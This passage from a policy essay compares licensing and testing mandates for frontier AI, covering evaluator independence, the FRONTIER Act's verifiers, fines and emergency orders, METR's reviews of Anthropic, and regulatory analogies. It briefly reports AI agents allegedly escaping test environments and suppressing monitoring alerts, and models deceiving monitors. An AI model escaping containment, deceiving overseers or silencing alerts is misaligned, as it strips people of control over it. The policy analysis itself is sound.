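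A licensing authority would have to rely on the same tests. If it followed the results in the first example, it would license 30 dangerous models and refuse 45 safe ones. It could ask for more evidence in doubtful cases, but so could an evaluator under a testing mandate with enough time and access. The weakness of the tests is therefore little reason to prefer either system. Licensing makes the biggest difference for the 70 dangerous models that fail, because it would bar their developers from releasing them despite the results.

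Official approval might also lead customers to trust the 30 dangerous models more than they should. Tests after release could find some of them, especially once testers can see which tools people have added and how they use them. UK AISI already tests models both before and after release, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*.

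## Who carries out the tests and who pays

The same test can produce different reports depending on who runs it. A developer can test a model from the start of training, but it loses money if the results delay the launch. An outside tester usually has less to lose from a delay but also has less access to the model. A testing law therefore has to specify who does the testing, what they may see, and who chooses and pays them.

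### Developers, government testers and private evaluators

| | Developer | Government body | Private evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Knows how it built the model | Knows about weapons and attacks, partly from classified sources | Can specialise, for example in deceptive behaviour |
| Access | Complete, from the start of training | What the law or an agreement provides | What the law or a contract provides |
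| Independence | Profits from the release | No commercial stake, but politicians can put pressure on it | Depends on who chooses and pays it |
| Speed | Can test each version at once | Slow to hire staff and clear them for secret work | Can hire quickly, but may need a licence first |
| Secrecy | Nothing has to leave the company | Can combine company secrets with classified data | May work for rival developers, and seldom sees classified data |

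Who should run a test depends partly on the danger it checks for. In October 2026 Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published principles for a law under which the government and private groups would both test models continuously. In Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), a committee aide suggests that tests for biological or nuclear weapons might need national security experts, while a private group might be well placed to test whether agents deceive their operators. This is sensible, because someone without classified knowledge may not recognise how close a model's advice comes to a working weapon.

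Khan thinks Congress should take government testing more seriously than OpenAI's blueprint does. The US government uses private assessors to check the security of cloud services it buys because there are too many for officials to check. Khan argues that this reason is weak for frontier AI, which has only about five developers. Government testers might also start work sooner, and they would avoid the conflict of interest that auditors face when the company they audit is their client. Khan accepts that a mix of government and private testing could make sense if the number of model versions and internal deployments grows.

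Government testers have conflicts of interest too. Few people outside the leading companies know how to test frontier models, so an agency has to hire from those companies, and some of its staff will hope to go back. Khan recommends keeping staff away from cases involving a former employer and making them wait before they return to industry.

Political pressure is harder to prevent. The June draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have let the Commerce Secretary appoint CAISI's director, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would also appoint the Under Secretary who licenses private verifiers. An administration that wanted a favourable finding could pressure either official. Private verifiers would be somewhat better protected, but the Under Secretary could still revoke their licences.

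### A developer that passes one check and fails the other

Suppose a developer's framework says it will filter out requests for help with weapons, test the filter on 500 such requests in English, and release the model if the filter stops at least 99% of them. The filter stops 498, or 99.6%, and the developer releases the model. A compliance auditor reads the records, confirms the developer ran the test and met its own threshold, and writes a clean report.

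An adequacy assessor then translates the same 500 requests into Swahili and finds that 150, or 30%, get through. The framework didn't cover other languages, so the developer has kept its promise, but it fails the adequacy assessment because anyone with translation software could get past the filter. Conversely, a developer with excellent safeguards can break its promise by skipping a minor test it had said it would run.

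Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, compares the two checks to marking an essay. A teacher can quickly see whether a student has answered the question, but takes much longer to judge the argument. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a compliance auditor therefore needs relevant technical experience but not a licence.

Bias is also harder to detect in an adequacy assessment than in a compliance audit. If an auditor overlooks a skipped test, someone can later find the gap in the records. But an assessor who calls weak safeguards adequate can say the risk seemed acceptable at the time, and other experts may agree.

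### How licensed verifiers would work

King traces the idea behind independent verification organisations to a 2023 proposal for "regulatory markets" by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark. The government would set goals and license private regulators, which would compete to find the best way to meet those goals.

To be licensed as a verifier under the FRONTIER Act, an organisation would have to submit a plan to the Under Secretary describing the tests and methods it would use, how it would keep them up to date, the qualifications of its staff, and how it would check that a developer had corrected a problem. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if the plan proved misleading, the verifier lost its independence, or new technology made its methods obsolete.

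The July text before the U.S. Congress would give verifiers a right of access to unredacted records, staff, systems and any other information they reasonably need. A developer could impose security rules, such as confidentiality, but only narrow ones that protect its business secrets. If the developer restricted the verifier's work in any important way, the verifier would have to say so in its report. The text does not expressly require verifiers to test models themselves, but their access to systems would allow them to, and the Under Secretary could require it by regulation.

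Each assessment would follow a timetable:

- At least every six months, the verifier sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time.
- Within 14 days, the developer tells the verifier how it will respond to the recommendations.
- Within another seven days, the verifier gives its opinion on whether that response is enough.
- Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the Under Secretary a summary that includes this opinion. It also publishes the report with sensitive details removed.

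If new information meant that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, the verifier would have to tell the Under Secretary within seven days rather than wait for its next report.

The 72 hours for referring an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary would start when the verifier reached its conclusion, not when it first saw something worrying. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a draft bill that Anthropic has shown to members of Congress would start the 72 hours even later, at the end of the evaluator's assessment. An evaluator that found the danger in the first week of an eight-week assessment could lawfully stay silent for another seven weeks.

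The main penalty for a careless verifier would be losing its licence. The July text protects licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed, unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Without some protection, few organisations might take on the work, since a single claim could bankrupt them. But this protection is broad, because the victims of a disaster could not sue a verifier that had merely been negligent.

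The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would review the market for licensed verifiers every year. It would count them, check whether they could meet demand, and report anything that threatened their independence from the AI industry. It could only recommend changes.

Verification would also start slowly. The largest developers would not have to hire a verifier until a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first verifier with capacity to take on a client. If the licensing rules took the full 180 days and the first such licence took another six months, the requirement would take effect about two years after the law passed.

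### Who chooses the evaluator

Under the July text, developers would choose their own verifiers. King expects competition to raise standards, because no developer would want a slow or incompetent verifier and the government would revoke the licences of bad ones. But developers would also have reason to prefer lenient verifiers, so leniency would win verifiers business as readily as speed would. The threat of losing a licence would discourage only leniency that officials could detect.

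The July text bars a developer and its compliance auditor from holding a financial interest in each other, and bars payments that depend on the result. It leaves the details of such rules for licensed verifiers to the Under Secretary. Anthropic's draft would also let developers pay their evaluators if the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny.

Even if payment by results is banned, verifiers still have a financial reason to please their clients. Suppose a verifier has two clients, each paying $10 million a year. It receives this year's fee whatever it writes, but a harsh report might cost it next year's contract, and with it half its income. Khan suggests making developers change auditors regularly and having someone other than the developer choose the auditor.

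Trahan took up the second idea in the revised FRONTIER Act, a summary of which came out on 19 November, according to Targeted News Service. The revision guarantees evaluators access and lets the government assign them to developers. This considerably improves on the July text, but the power to assign evaluators has no effect if officials never use it. A duty to assign them would be more reliable, with exceptions when only one organisation has the necessary skills.

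Hashim and colleagues report that the draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies instead of using private verifiers. These evaluators could examine a model before the company's staff began using it, and might notice when someone quietly dropped a test. But working every day with the people they were supposed to check might lead them to share those people's assumptions. Rotating evaluators regularly would reduce this risk, though each new one would need time to learn how the company worked.

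### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Two reviews by METR in autumn 2026 show what a private evaluator can do when a developer cooperates. *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, the first of these, was published on 20 October and examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm through misalignment.

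METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and less because of the company's safeguards and training. METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that the methods behind it would have detected a higher risk.

Through its access, METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. These led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

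The second review, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, came out on 5 November. METR used internal company data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. METR also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

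The two findings are more worrying together than separately. If the risk is low mainly because the models aren't capable enough to be dangerous, it may not stay low for long when they are improving twice as fast. At that pace, a verifier that reported every six months would face as much change between reports as it once would have in a year.

Anthropic removed from the published assessment most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up their research. That is a legitimate concern, since spreading the methods could increase the risk METR was studying. But without that evidence, outsiders cannot check METR's estimate and have to rely on its judgement. The July FRONTIER Act would improve on this by giving officials the full report on request and letting the Under Secretary review disputed redactions.

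METR's criticisms also show that an evaluator can be frank about a developer that has agreed to work with it. They are weaker evidence of how evaluators would behave in a commercial market, because METR is a nonprofit with a reputation for independence to protect, and a company that expected a damaging review could have refused to cooperate. Neither review gave METR any power over Anthropic's releases.

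### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when companies stop choosing their auditors comes from a two-year experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). Regulators there required some factories to have private auditors measure their pollution. Each factory normally hired and paid its own auditor, which sent its findings to the state regulator.

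The researchers worked with the regulator and divided 473 factories at random into two groups. The old rules continued at 240 of them. At the other 233, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent other technicians to repeat some of the measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

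Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot in smoke, but when the measurements were repeated, 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met a pollution limit.

Factories under the new rules also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between factories, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more honestly under the new one, so the difference came from their incentives rather than from which auditors the researchers had hired.

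The experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from taking the choice of auditor away from the factories, because every factory in the second group also had the central payments and the repeat measurements. An AI law that copied only the random assignment of auditors might achieve much less.

Repeat measurements would be harder to copy in AI testing. A second technician can measure the same chimney and compare the two numbers, whereas a second AI evaluator can rerun a test or reread the records but cannot measure whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. The July FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. These repeat assessments would work best for specific claims, such as how often a filter stopped a dangerous request, and it would be wise to pay evaluators for accuracy only on such claims.

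Random assignment would also work differently for about five developers than for hundreds of factories. There might be only two or three qualified verifiers, and one might already be advising a rival developer. The government could still choose from a short list after excluding verifiers with conflicts of interest. Developers would need strong protection for their secrets, since they would have to open their systems to an organisation they had not chosen.

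Auditors probably face similar pressure in both industries, though it could be greater in AI because a verifier with very few possible clients would suffer more from losing one. The experiment is therefore a good reason to pay AI verifiers from a common fund and let someone other than the developer choose them, but its 80% figure can't be used to estimate how much this would help.

### Can evaluators keep up?

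Independent evaluators cannot do much if they have too little time. Suppose five developers each release four models a year that need a full evaluation, and each evaluation takes a team of six people eight weeks. A team that spends 40 weeks a year on evaluations can complete five. Suppose also each evaluator costs $400,000 a year, including equipment and overheads.

| Teams | Staff | Yearly cost | Share of 20 releases fully tested | Share of 40 releases fully tested |
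|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | $4.8 million | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 24 | $9.6 million | 100% | 50% |
| 8 | 48 | $19.2 million | 100% | 100% |

Four teams would use almost all of CAISI's current annual budget of about $10 million, leaving hardly anything for its research, its guidance or its work with other agencies. They could just about test 20 models a year if the releases were evenly spaced. But if six models arrived in the same week, two would have to wait eight weeks for a team. With a 60-day deadline, testers would then have four days to test each of them before the developer could release it.

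Khan's objection to the deadline in OpenAI's blueprint matters in practice because the deadline would constrain developers least when CAISI was busiest. Developers could create such a busy period without planning to, because companies often launch new models soon after their rivals do.

The June draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, through the 2029 fiscal year according to King. That is about five times the cost of the eight teams in the table, but Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate spending law. King wants Congress to invest heavily in CAISI even if private verifiers do the assessments, because both the verifiers and the government could use its testing methods.

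Staff and secure facilities may limit testing more than money does. Khan points out that running a finished model for tests takes much less computing power than training one. Special hiring rules could help CAISI recruit faster, but would not by themselves let it match the salaries that AI companies pay. CAISI would also have to write standards, certify private assessors and develop new ways to measure AI-driven research, often with the same few experts. Private verifiers could pay more, but they would compete for those experts too.

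Congress could charge developers for each evaluation so that the evaluator's budget grows with its workload. In the example, one evaluation takes 48 weeks of staff time and costs $480,000, less than 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year. A fee paid to the government would not create the same conflict of interest as a private contract, because a developer that disliked the result could not hire a different evaluator. The evaluator could also save time by testing small updates briefly and reserving full teams for models with new abilities.

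## Consequences of a bad result where no licence is needed

A developer that tests its model, finds a serious danger and releases the model anyway may not have broken any law. The American state laws and the July text of the FRONTIER Act mainly punish developers for breaching duties, such as failing to file a report or ignoring a promise in their framework, rather than for bad test results. Other consequences can follow, but each requires somebody to act, and most come after the release.

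| Consequence | What triggers it | Who has to act | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication of results | Release of the model | Customers, investors, journalists | Usually after release |
| Loss of government contracts | A purchasing rule or an agency's decision | Federal agencies | At the next purchase or renewal |
| Fine | Breach of a legal duty | An attorney general, in court | Months or years later |
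| Corrective order | A specific fault | The regulator | Once the regulator knows of the fault |
| Emergency order | An urgent danger | The Commerce Secretary | At once |
| Damages | Harm to somebody | The victims, in court | Often years after the harm |

Publication costs the government almost nothing, but it seldom comes early enough to influence a launch. The July text before the U.S. Congress allows a developer to publish its test results when it releases the model. If the first customers must keep the model confidential for security reasons, the developer can send its report to the Under Secretary alone and publish it later. A bad result can still deter business customers. For example, a hospital that used a model after reading that it had failed a safety test might have to defend that choice in court.

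An agency can stop buying from a company without suing it, so losing government contracts can hurt a company sooner than a fine. If federal agencies provided 2% of a company's $50 billion annual revenue, a ban on federal purchases would cost it $1 billion a year. The loss would be much larger if the ban also covered contractors that use its model in government work. But officials could use such a ban to punish a company without showing that its model was unsafe.

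### Fines and corrective orders

The July text sets fines of up to $1 million per violation per day for developers that breach their main duties, such as following their framework, reporting on each new model and, for the largest developers, giving a verifier access. State attorneys general who have signed up to receive developers' reports can also sue, which would matter if the federal government were reluctant to punish a favoured company. However, a federal suit over the same breach would block the state's case or put it on hold.

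If a verifier finds a developer's safeguards inadequate and recommends a stronger filter, the developer faces a fine for failing to answer or for misrepresenting its plans to the Under Secretary, but the bill contains no separate fine for refusing to install the filter. This leaves a gap where penalties matter most. Officials could partly close it through their minimum requirements for frameworks. If every framework had to include a promise to carry out a verifier's recommendations, a developer that refused would violate its framework, and the attorney general could sue.

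Trahan's November revision of the bill adds a more direct remedy, the corrective order, which requires a developer to fix a particular fault. For the filter that missed 30% of dangerous requests in Swahili, an order could give the developer 30 days to raise the success rate to 99%, and an evaluator could then rerun the same requests. Corrective orders work well when somebody knows how to fix the fault. They are much less useful for a model that deceives its monitors, because researchers have no reliable way to remove that tendency, and the only safe order may be to stop using the model.

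### Emergency orders

The July text would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order could cover the model's development, its release or its use inside the company. A narrower order could, for example, exclude one group of users or allow release only with certain safeguards.

The word "imminent" may limit the Secretary less than it appears to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of certain disasters. Read literally, these definitions would let the Secretary act on a risk that exists today even if the disaster might be years away, though a court might well require something more urgent.

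If a developer takes all the time it has to ask for a hearing, the procedure runs as follows:

- **Day 0:** The Secretary issues a provisional order on the basis of a preliminary judgement. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
- **Day 10:** The developer applies for a hearing, at which the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order.
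- **Day 40:** The Secretary's time to decide runs out.
- **Day 45:** The provisional order expires, unless a final order has replaced it.

A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but must make a new written finding on the current facts for each renewal.

The burden of proof protects developers less than it might, because the Secretary who issued the order also decides the outcome of the hearing. Courts cannot review a provisional order, except on constitutional grounds, until the Secretary has issued a final one. The federal district court in Washington can then overturn the final order if it is arbitrary or unlawful, but the order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it. A developer could therefore lose 45 days of sales to a mistaken order without a judge considering the evidence, though that risk may be acceptable in a real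 emergency.

Anyone who violates an emergency order faces a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day. A wilful violation is also a crime, with a maximum of ten years in prison.

A shutdown order is useless if the company cannot shut the model down. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July, is meant to address this. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), developers of the most powerful models would have to build in a means of shutting them down, or pay up to $2 million a day. In emergencies such as a loss of control, the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown, and a company that defied the order could pay up to $20 million a day. The department's cybersecurity agency would decide which companies, models and incidents the rules covered.

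Congress would have to reconcile the two bills before passing both. The July FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law expressly refers to that procedure. If the bills were not reconciled, a company that received a shutdown order from Homeland Security could argue that only the Commerce Secretary had the power to issue it.

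### Where an order comes too late

An emergency order binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly joins them in the forbidden activity. It normally also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a company could not escape the order by lightly retraining the model and renaming it.

These rules do little once a developer has published the weights. An order against the developer does not bind someone who has already downloaded them and acts independently, and a corrective order cannot repair that person's copy. An order on open weights therefore has to come before publication, which is another reason for the notice period that the July text lacks.

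Harm during internal use can also happen before officials know there is anything to stop. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The complaint adds that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident would start only once the developer had the facts, so an order could not have prevented this attack, though it might have prevented the next.

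A duty to contain models would apply earlier. After the attack, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted to add such a duty (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). It could require developers to test a closed environment before putting a dangerous model inside it, and to have someone watching who can stop the test.

### Whether a power to halt is a licence

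Release remains lawful by default under the emergency power, so the July text is still not a licensing law. However, a developer whose model is under an order must wait to release it until the order expires or the Secretary lifts it. One provisional order, one final order and three renewals could keep a model off the market for 405 days, by which time it would probably be obsolete. But the Secretary would have to justify the final order and every renewal in writing, and the developer could challenge each one in court.

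Officials could still create licensing in practice by hinting that they would issue an order unless a company showed them its model first. The July text offers some protection by binding even the President to its procedure, which would be a significant limit after the export controls of June 2026.

The bill's protection for developers is incomplete. An administration could use another law and give a different reason, such as foreign access to American technology. The developer would then have to persuade a court that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason. The bill also does not stop officials from making a polite request, which a nervous company might grant.

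### When breaking the rules pays

A fine deters a company only if it expects to lose more by breaking the rule than it gains. Let G be the gain from releasing the model, P the penalty, and q the chance that the company will have to pay. The condition for deterrence is:

q × P > G

A hypothetical company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day. If a new model adds 10% to that, each day of early release brings in an extra $13.7 million. The table compares this amount with the maximum fine for a single violation, assuming the company is certain to pay it.

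| Breach | Maximum fine per day | Extra revenue left after the fine | Yearly revenue above which the fine is smaller than the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary duty, FRONTIER Act | $1 million | $12.7 million | $3.65 billion |
| No kill switch, AI Kill Switch Act | $2 million | $11.7 million | $7.3 billion |
| Emergency order, FRONTIER Act | $10 million | $3.7 million | $36.5 billion |
| Shutdown order, AI Kill Switch Act | $20 million | A loss of $6.3 million | $73 billion |

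On these figures, the company could defy an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act, pay the full fine and still be $3.7 million a day better off. The last column shows that fixed maximum fines are weakest against the largest companies, which are also the most likely to have the most capable models. A limit based on revenue avoids this problem. Europe's 3% maximum would allow a fine of $1.5 billion in this example, or about 110 days of the extra revenue.

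The example treats all the extra revenue as profit. If half of it went on computing and other costs, the daily gain would be $6.85 million, and a $10 million fine would be enough to deter the company if it saw at least a 69% chance of paying it. Prosecutors could also bring several charges. Fines for two violations of an emergency order, or 14 of the ordinary duties, would exceed $13.7 million a day. The July text does not explain how to count violations, so the total might depend on whether a court treated each forbidden customer as a separate violation.

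If the chance of paying were only one in four, the daily penalty would have to exceed about $55 million to cancel the original gain. Officials would almost certainly notice a company selling a model in defiance of an order, but they could easily miss a skipped test. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists the work the bill gives the new Under Secretary, from licensing verifiers to reviewing every incident report. The July text creates this post in a single definition and provides no money beyond a fee to cover the cost of registering developers.

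A company also could not go on paying fines indefinitely. If it violated an emergency order, the attorney general could ask a court for an injunction, which the court would have to grant if it found a violation. Continued sales would then be contempt of court, and executives who had wilfully broken the order could go to prison. The company might also lose customers. A 1% loss of revenue would be $1.37 million a day, more than the maximum fine for an ordinary breach.

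Few companies would openly defy an emergency order in these circumstances, even if they would profit after paying the fine. Comparing the fine with the profit is a better guide to whether companies would comply with the ordinary duties, where breaches are harder to detect, the maximum fine is a tenth as large and the bill provides no prison sentence.

### Liability and the Senate's duty of care

Damages have no fixed daily maximum, so they could deter a company that fines would not. People who sue for negligence must normally show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable precautions, and that this caused their loss. A bad test result that the company ignored would be strong evidence that its precautions were inadequate. Causation is harder to prove, especially if a criminal used the model, because the company can argue that the criminal would have succeeded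 without the model.

The threat of damages also weakens when the harm exceeds what the company could pay. Suppose releasing a model 60 days early brings in $822 million and carries a 0.1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $1 billion, which is more than the early release brings in. But a company worth $500 billion cannot lose more than that, so its expected loss is only $500 million. It would gain by releasing the model early even if courts always held it liable. If courts held it liable only half the time, its expected loss would fall to $250 million.

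In September 2026, Senate negotiators discussed writing a duty of care into federal law. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes a proposal that would require developers to show they were taking reasonable precautions, and perhaps let the Commerce Secretary demand proof. According to Stan, a company could have gone to federal court if the government blocked its model using the power in the draft.

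Under this duty, a company that released a model knowing its safeguards were inadequate could break the law even if it had filed every report. The July FRONTIER Act largely misses this case. Officials could also act before anyone was hurt, whereas a negligence suit normally requires that someone has already been harmed. But it is hard to decide what counts as reasonable. If all the leading developers neglect the same precaution, a court may hesitate to find that any one of them acted unreasonably.

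John Thune and Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, led the Senate talks on AI safety. The main dispute was over who would run the safety tests. On 29 September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks were at a standstill. Cruz said the committee could not take up a bill until after the November election. In October, a House Democrat released a separate draft to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

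### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under two existing general state laws. The unfair competition law covers misleading business practices, and the public nuisance law covers conduct that endangers or obstructs the public.

The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment, with their usual safeguards removed. OpenAI allegedly missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, and broke its own internal policies. According to the complaint, OpenAI also admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet decided whether these allegations are true or amount to violations of the law. OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out over a problem every major AI lab had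 identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The nuisance claim could have the wider effect. If it succeeds, a developer could be liable for endangering the public through its own tests, before it has released anything and without breaking any law written for AI. The claim about misleading statements may be easier to win, because the state would not need to prove that the tests were unreasonably dangerous. But it can succeed only against a company that has made reassuring statements. The day after California sued, the law firm WilmerHale advised clients in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) to "think carefully before making voluntary commitments".

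Boone reports that Bonta wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. Unlike a fixed daily fine, taking away profits ties the penalty to the gain. But it is not enough by itself to deter companies if they often escape the penalty. A company with a one-in-two chance of losing in court would keep half its gain on average, so the court would have to add a penalty as large as the gain just to make the company break even.

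The July FRONTIER Act would probably allow such suits, because it preserves state laws that apply generally and do not target AI developers.

### Does liability discourage testing?

California is using some of OpenAI's own findings against it. Bonta cited the company's disclosure that agents working inside OpenAI could suppress monitoring alerts and its later report that more capable models are harder to supervise. A lawyer at another developer might conclude that California would have less to use against OpenAI if the company had studied these problems less.

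Suppose a company sees a 20% chance that a thorough test will reveal a danger and force a 60-day delay costing $822 million. The expected cost of testing is about $164 million. If the company skips the test, it might expect to pay $50 million in damages for carelessness. Even if the law added a guaranteed fine of $1 million a day for 60 days, skipping the test would cost $110 million, so the company would still save money by not testing. A larger fine for skipping the test would change this, but the company could still choose a test that was unlikely to find anything.

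Courts can weaken this incentive not to look for problems by treating deliberate ignorance as harshly as knowledge. But they need evidence that the company chose not to look, and a company that wants to avoid awkward findings will probably also avoid recording its reasons.

Congress could instead offer a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from certain legal consequences if it meets conditions. One version would keep a developer's report of a danger out of court. That would make reporting safer for the company, but victims could lose their best evidence that it knew about the danger. A broader version would prevent people from suing over harm caused by a model that had passed the required tests. Developers would then have little reason to investigate anything the tests did not cover.

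The July text gives developers neither kind of protection. It exempts verifiers' reports from freedom of information requests, but the attorney general can still read them in full and use them to enforce the law.

Congress could limit this drawback by protecting developers only when they act on the dangers they find. A developer that promptly reported a danger and held its model back until it had fixed the problem would not be fined for what it had found. If it reported the danger but released the model without fixing it, it would get no protection, and the report would be evidence against it. The protection should cover only government fines, because tests can injure outsiders, as the Hugging Face attack showed, and a prompt report would not compensate them.

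## Testing duties without licences in other industries

AI testing laws are too new to have much of a record, but comparable rules for chemicals, cars, company mergers and aircraft have decades of results. Some let a company go ahead unless officials object, while others make it wait for approval.

| Rule | If officials stay silent | Standard | Who examines the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing US chemicals, before 2016 | The company may keep selling | No "unreasonable risk" | The company, if officials first justified a test |
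| European chemicals | The company may sell three weeks after filing its data | A list of required data | The company |
| US cars | The company may sell | Federal safety standards | The company, then the regulator |
| European cars | The company must wait | European and UN standards | An approval authority |
| US mergers | The companies may merge when the waiting period ends | No substantial loss of competition | Government lawyers and economists |
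| US aircraft | The company must wait | Federal design rules | The regulator, and company staff acting for it |

### Chemicals

Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, companies had to test the chemicals they sold only if the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required it. Before the 2016 reform, the U.S. Code's *Testing of chemical substances and mixtures* required the EPA to make a formal finding first. The EPA had to find either that a chemical "may present an unreasonable risk", or that companies made it in large quantities and much of it reached people or the environment. In both cases, it also had to show that existing data were insufficient and that testing was necessary. The first route was nearly circular, because the EPA needed evidence of a danger before it could require the tests that would reveal it.

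About 62,000 chemicals were already in use when the EPA began its reviews in 1979. By 2005 it had required tests for fewer than 200 of them, according to *Chemical Regulation* (2005), a report by the GAO, Congress's audit office. Many of the rest probably needed no test, but basic data were missing even for the most common chemicals. In 1998 the EPA looked for public data on the 2,863 chemicals that companies made or imported more than a million pounds of a year. It found none for 43% of them on any of six basic measures of toxicity and behaviour in the environment.

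Each demand for tests also took years. GAO's 2013 report *Chemical Regulation* found that the EPA could take three to five years to complete a rule requiring tests, and that companies could then take another two to two and a half years to do the testing.

The test results led to little regulation. GAO's 1991 report *Toxic Substances* found that the EPA had received results for only 22 chemicals and assessed 13 of them. The EPA concluded that three were dangerous but regulated none, because it did not consider the risks significant or unreasonable. In 1989 the EPA did order companies to phase out most uses of asbestos, which causes lung cancer. A federal appeals court threw out the order two years later, ruling that the agency lacked "substantial evidence". GAO told Congress that by 2009 the EPA had restricted only five existing chemicals under the act.

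The EPA did better with new chemicals. A company had to give 90 days' notice before making one, and could start if the agency did not act in that time. The notice did not require tests, so officials usually estimated toxicity from similar molecules. But if they lacked the data to judge a chemical that might be dangerous, they could restrict its production until they received the data.

By 2005 this process had led to some action on more than 3,500 of 32,000 new chemicals, or about 11%. In over 1,600 of these cases the company withdrew its notice, sometimes after officials had signalled that they would ask for tests or restrictions. Some companies may have given up harmless products because testing cost too much. Even so, the agency influenced far more products before they went on sale than afterwards under the same act.

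*Title I of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (Yen and Bowers, 2021) explains that Congress amended the act in 2016 partly because of long-standing concerns about the EPA's position. Under *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* of the U.S. Code, the EPA can now require new information by order when it needs it for certain purposes, such as reviewing a chemical. It no longer has to find a possible danger first or write a regulation for each test.

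The reform also replaced the notice rule for new chemicals with something close to a licence. A company must now wait until the EPA decides on the risk, even if the agency misses its deadline. GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) found that the EPA had missed most of its deadlines for new and existing chemicals since 2016, partly because it had not planned its workforce properly. Congress had changed the rule without ensuring that the agency had the staff to carry it out.

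The European Union requires safety data on chemicals without making every chemical wait for approval. Article 5 of its REACH regulation, which took effect in 2007, is titled "No data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must register it and supply data, with more data required for larger quantities. The company can start making or importing the substance three weeks after filing unless the European Chemicals Agency objects. Only certain especially dangerous substances also need authorisation, which is a licence for particular uses.

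Companies had until 2018 to comply for existing chemicals, and by then they had registered more than 20,000 substances. Some registrations may include poor data, because the agency's first check establishes only that a file is complete. REACH originally required a closer check of just 5% of the files, and the EU raised this to 20% in 2020.

An AI version of the rule would be "no evaluation, no release". The law would list the tests, the developer would file the results, and the model could be released a few weeks later unless officials used a separate power to stop it. The main difficulty is that AI evaluators are still developing their test methods, whereas toxicologists have internationally agreed ones. A test that takes five years can also still be useful for a chemical, which stays the same for decades, but a frontier model would be obsolete by the time the test finished.

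### Cars

American carmakers certify their own vehicles. The European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, explains in its *Comparative Overview EU-US Vehicle Standards* that these carmakers can sell a car without any authority's approval, whereas European authorities must first verify that a new type of vehicle meets the standards, a step called type approval.

American carmakers do not choose what to certify, however, because federal safety standards apply to all of them. The law requires the regulator to write these standards in objective terms, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. A standard might limit the force on a dummy's chest in a crash at a set speed. Two laboratories that run the same test should get similar results, so a maker can tell before launch whether its car will pass.

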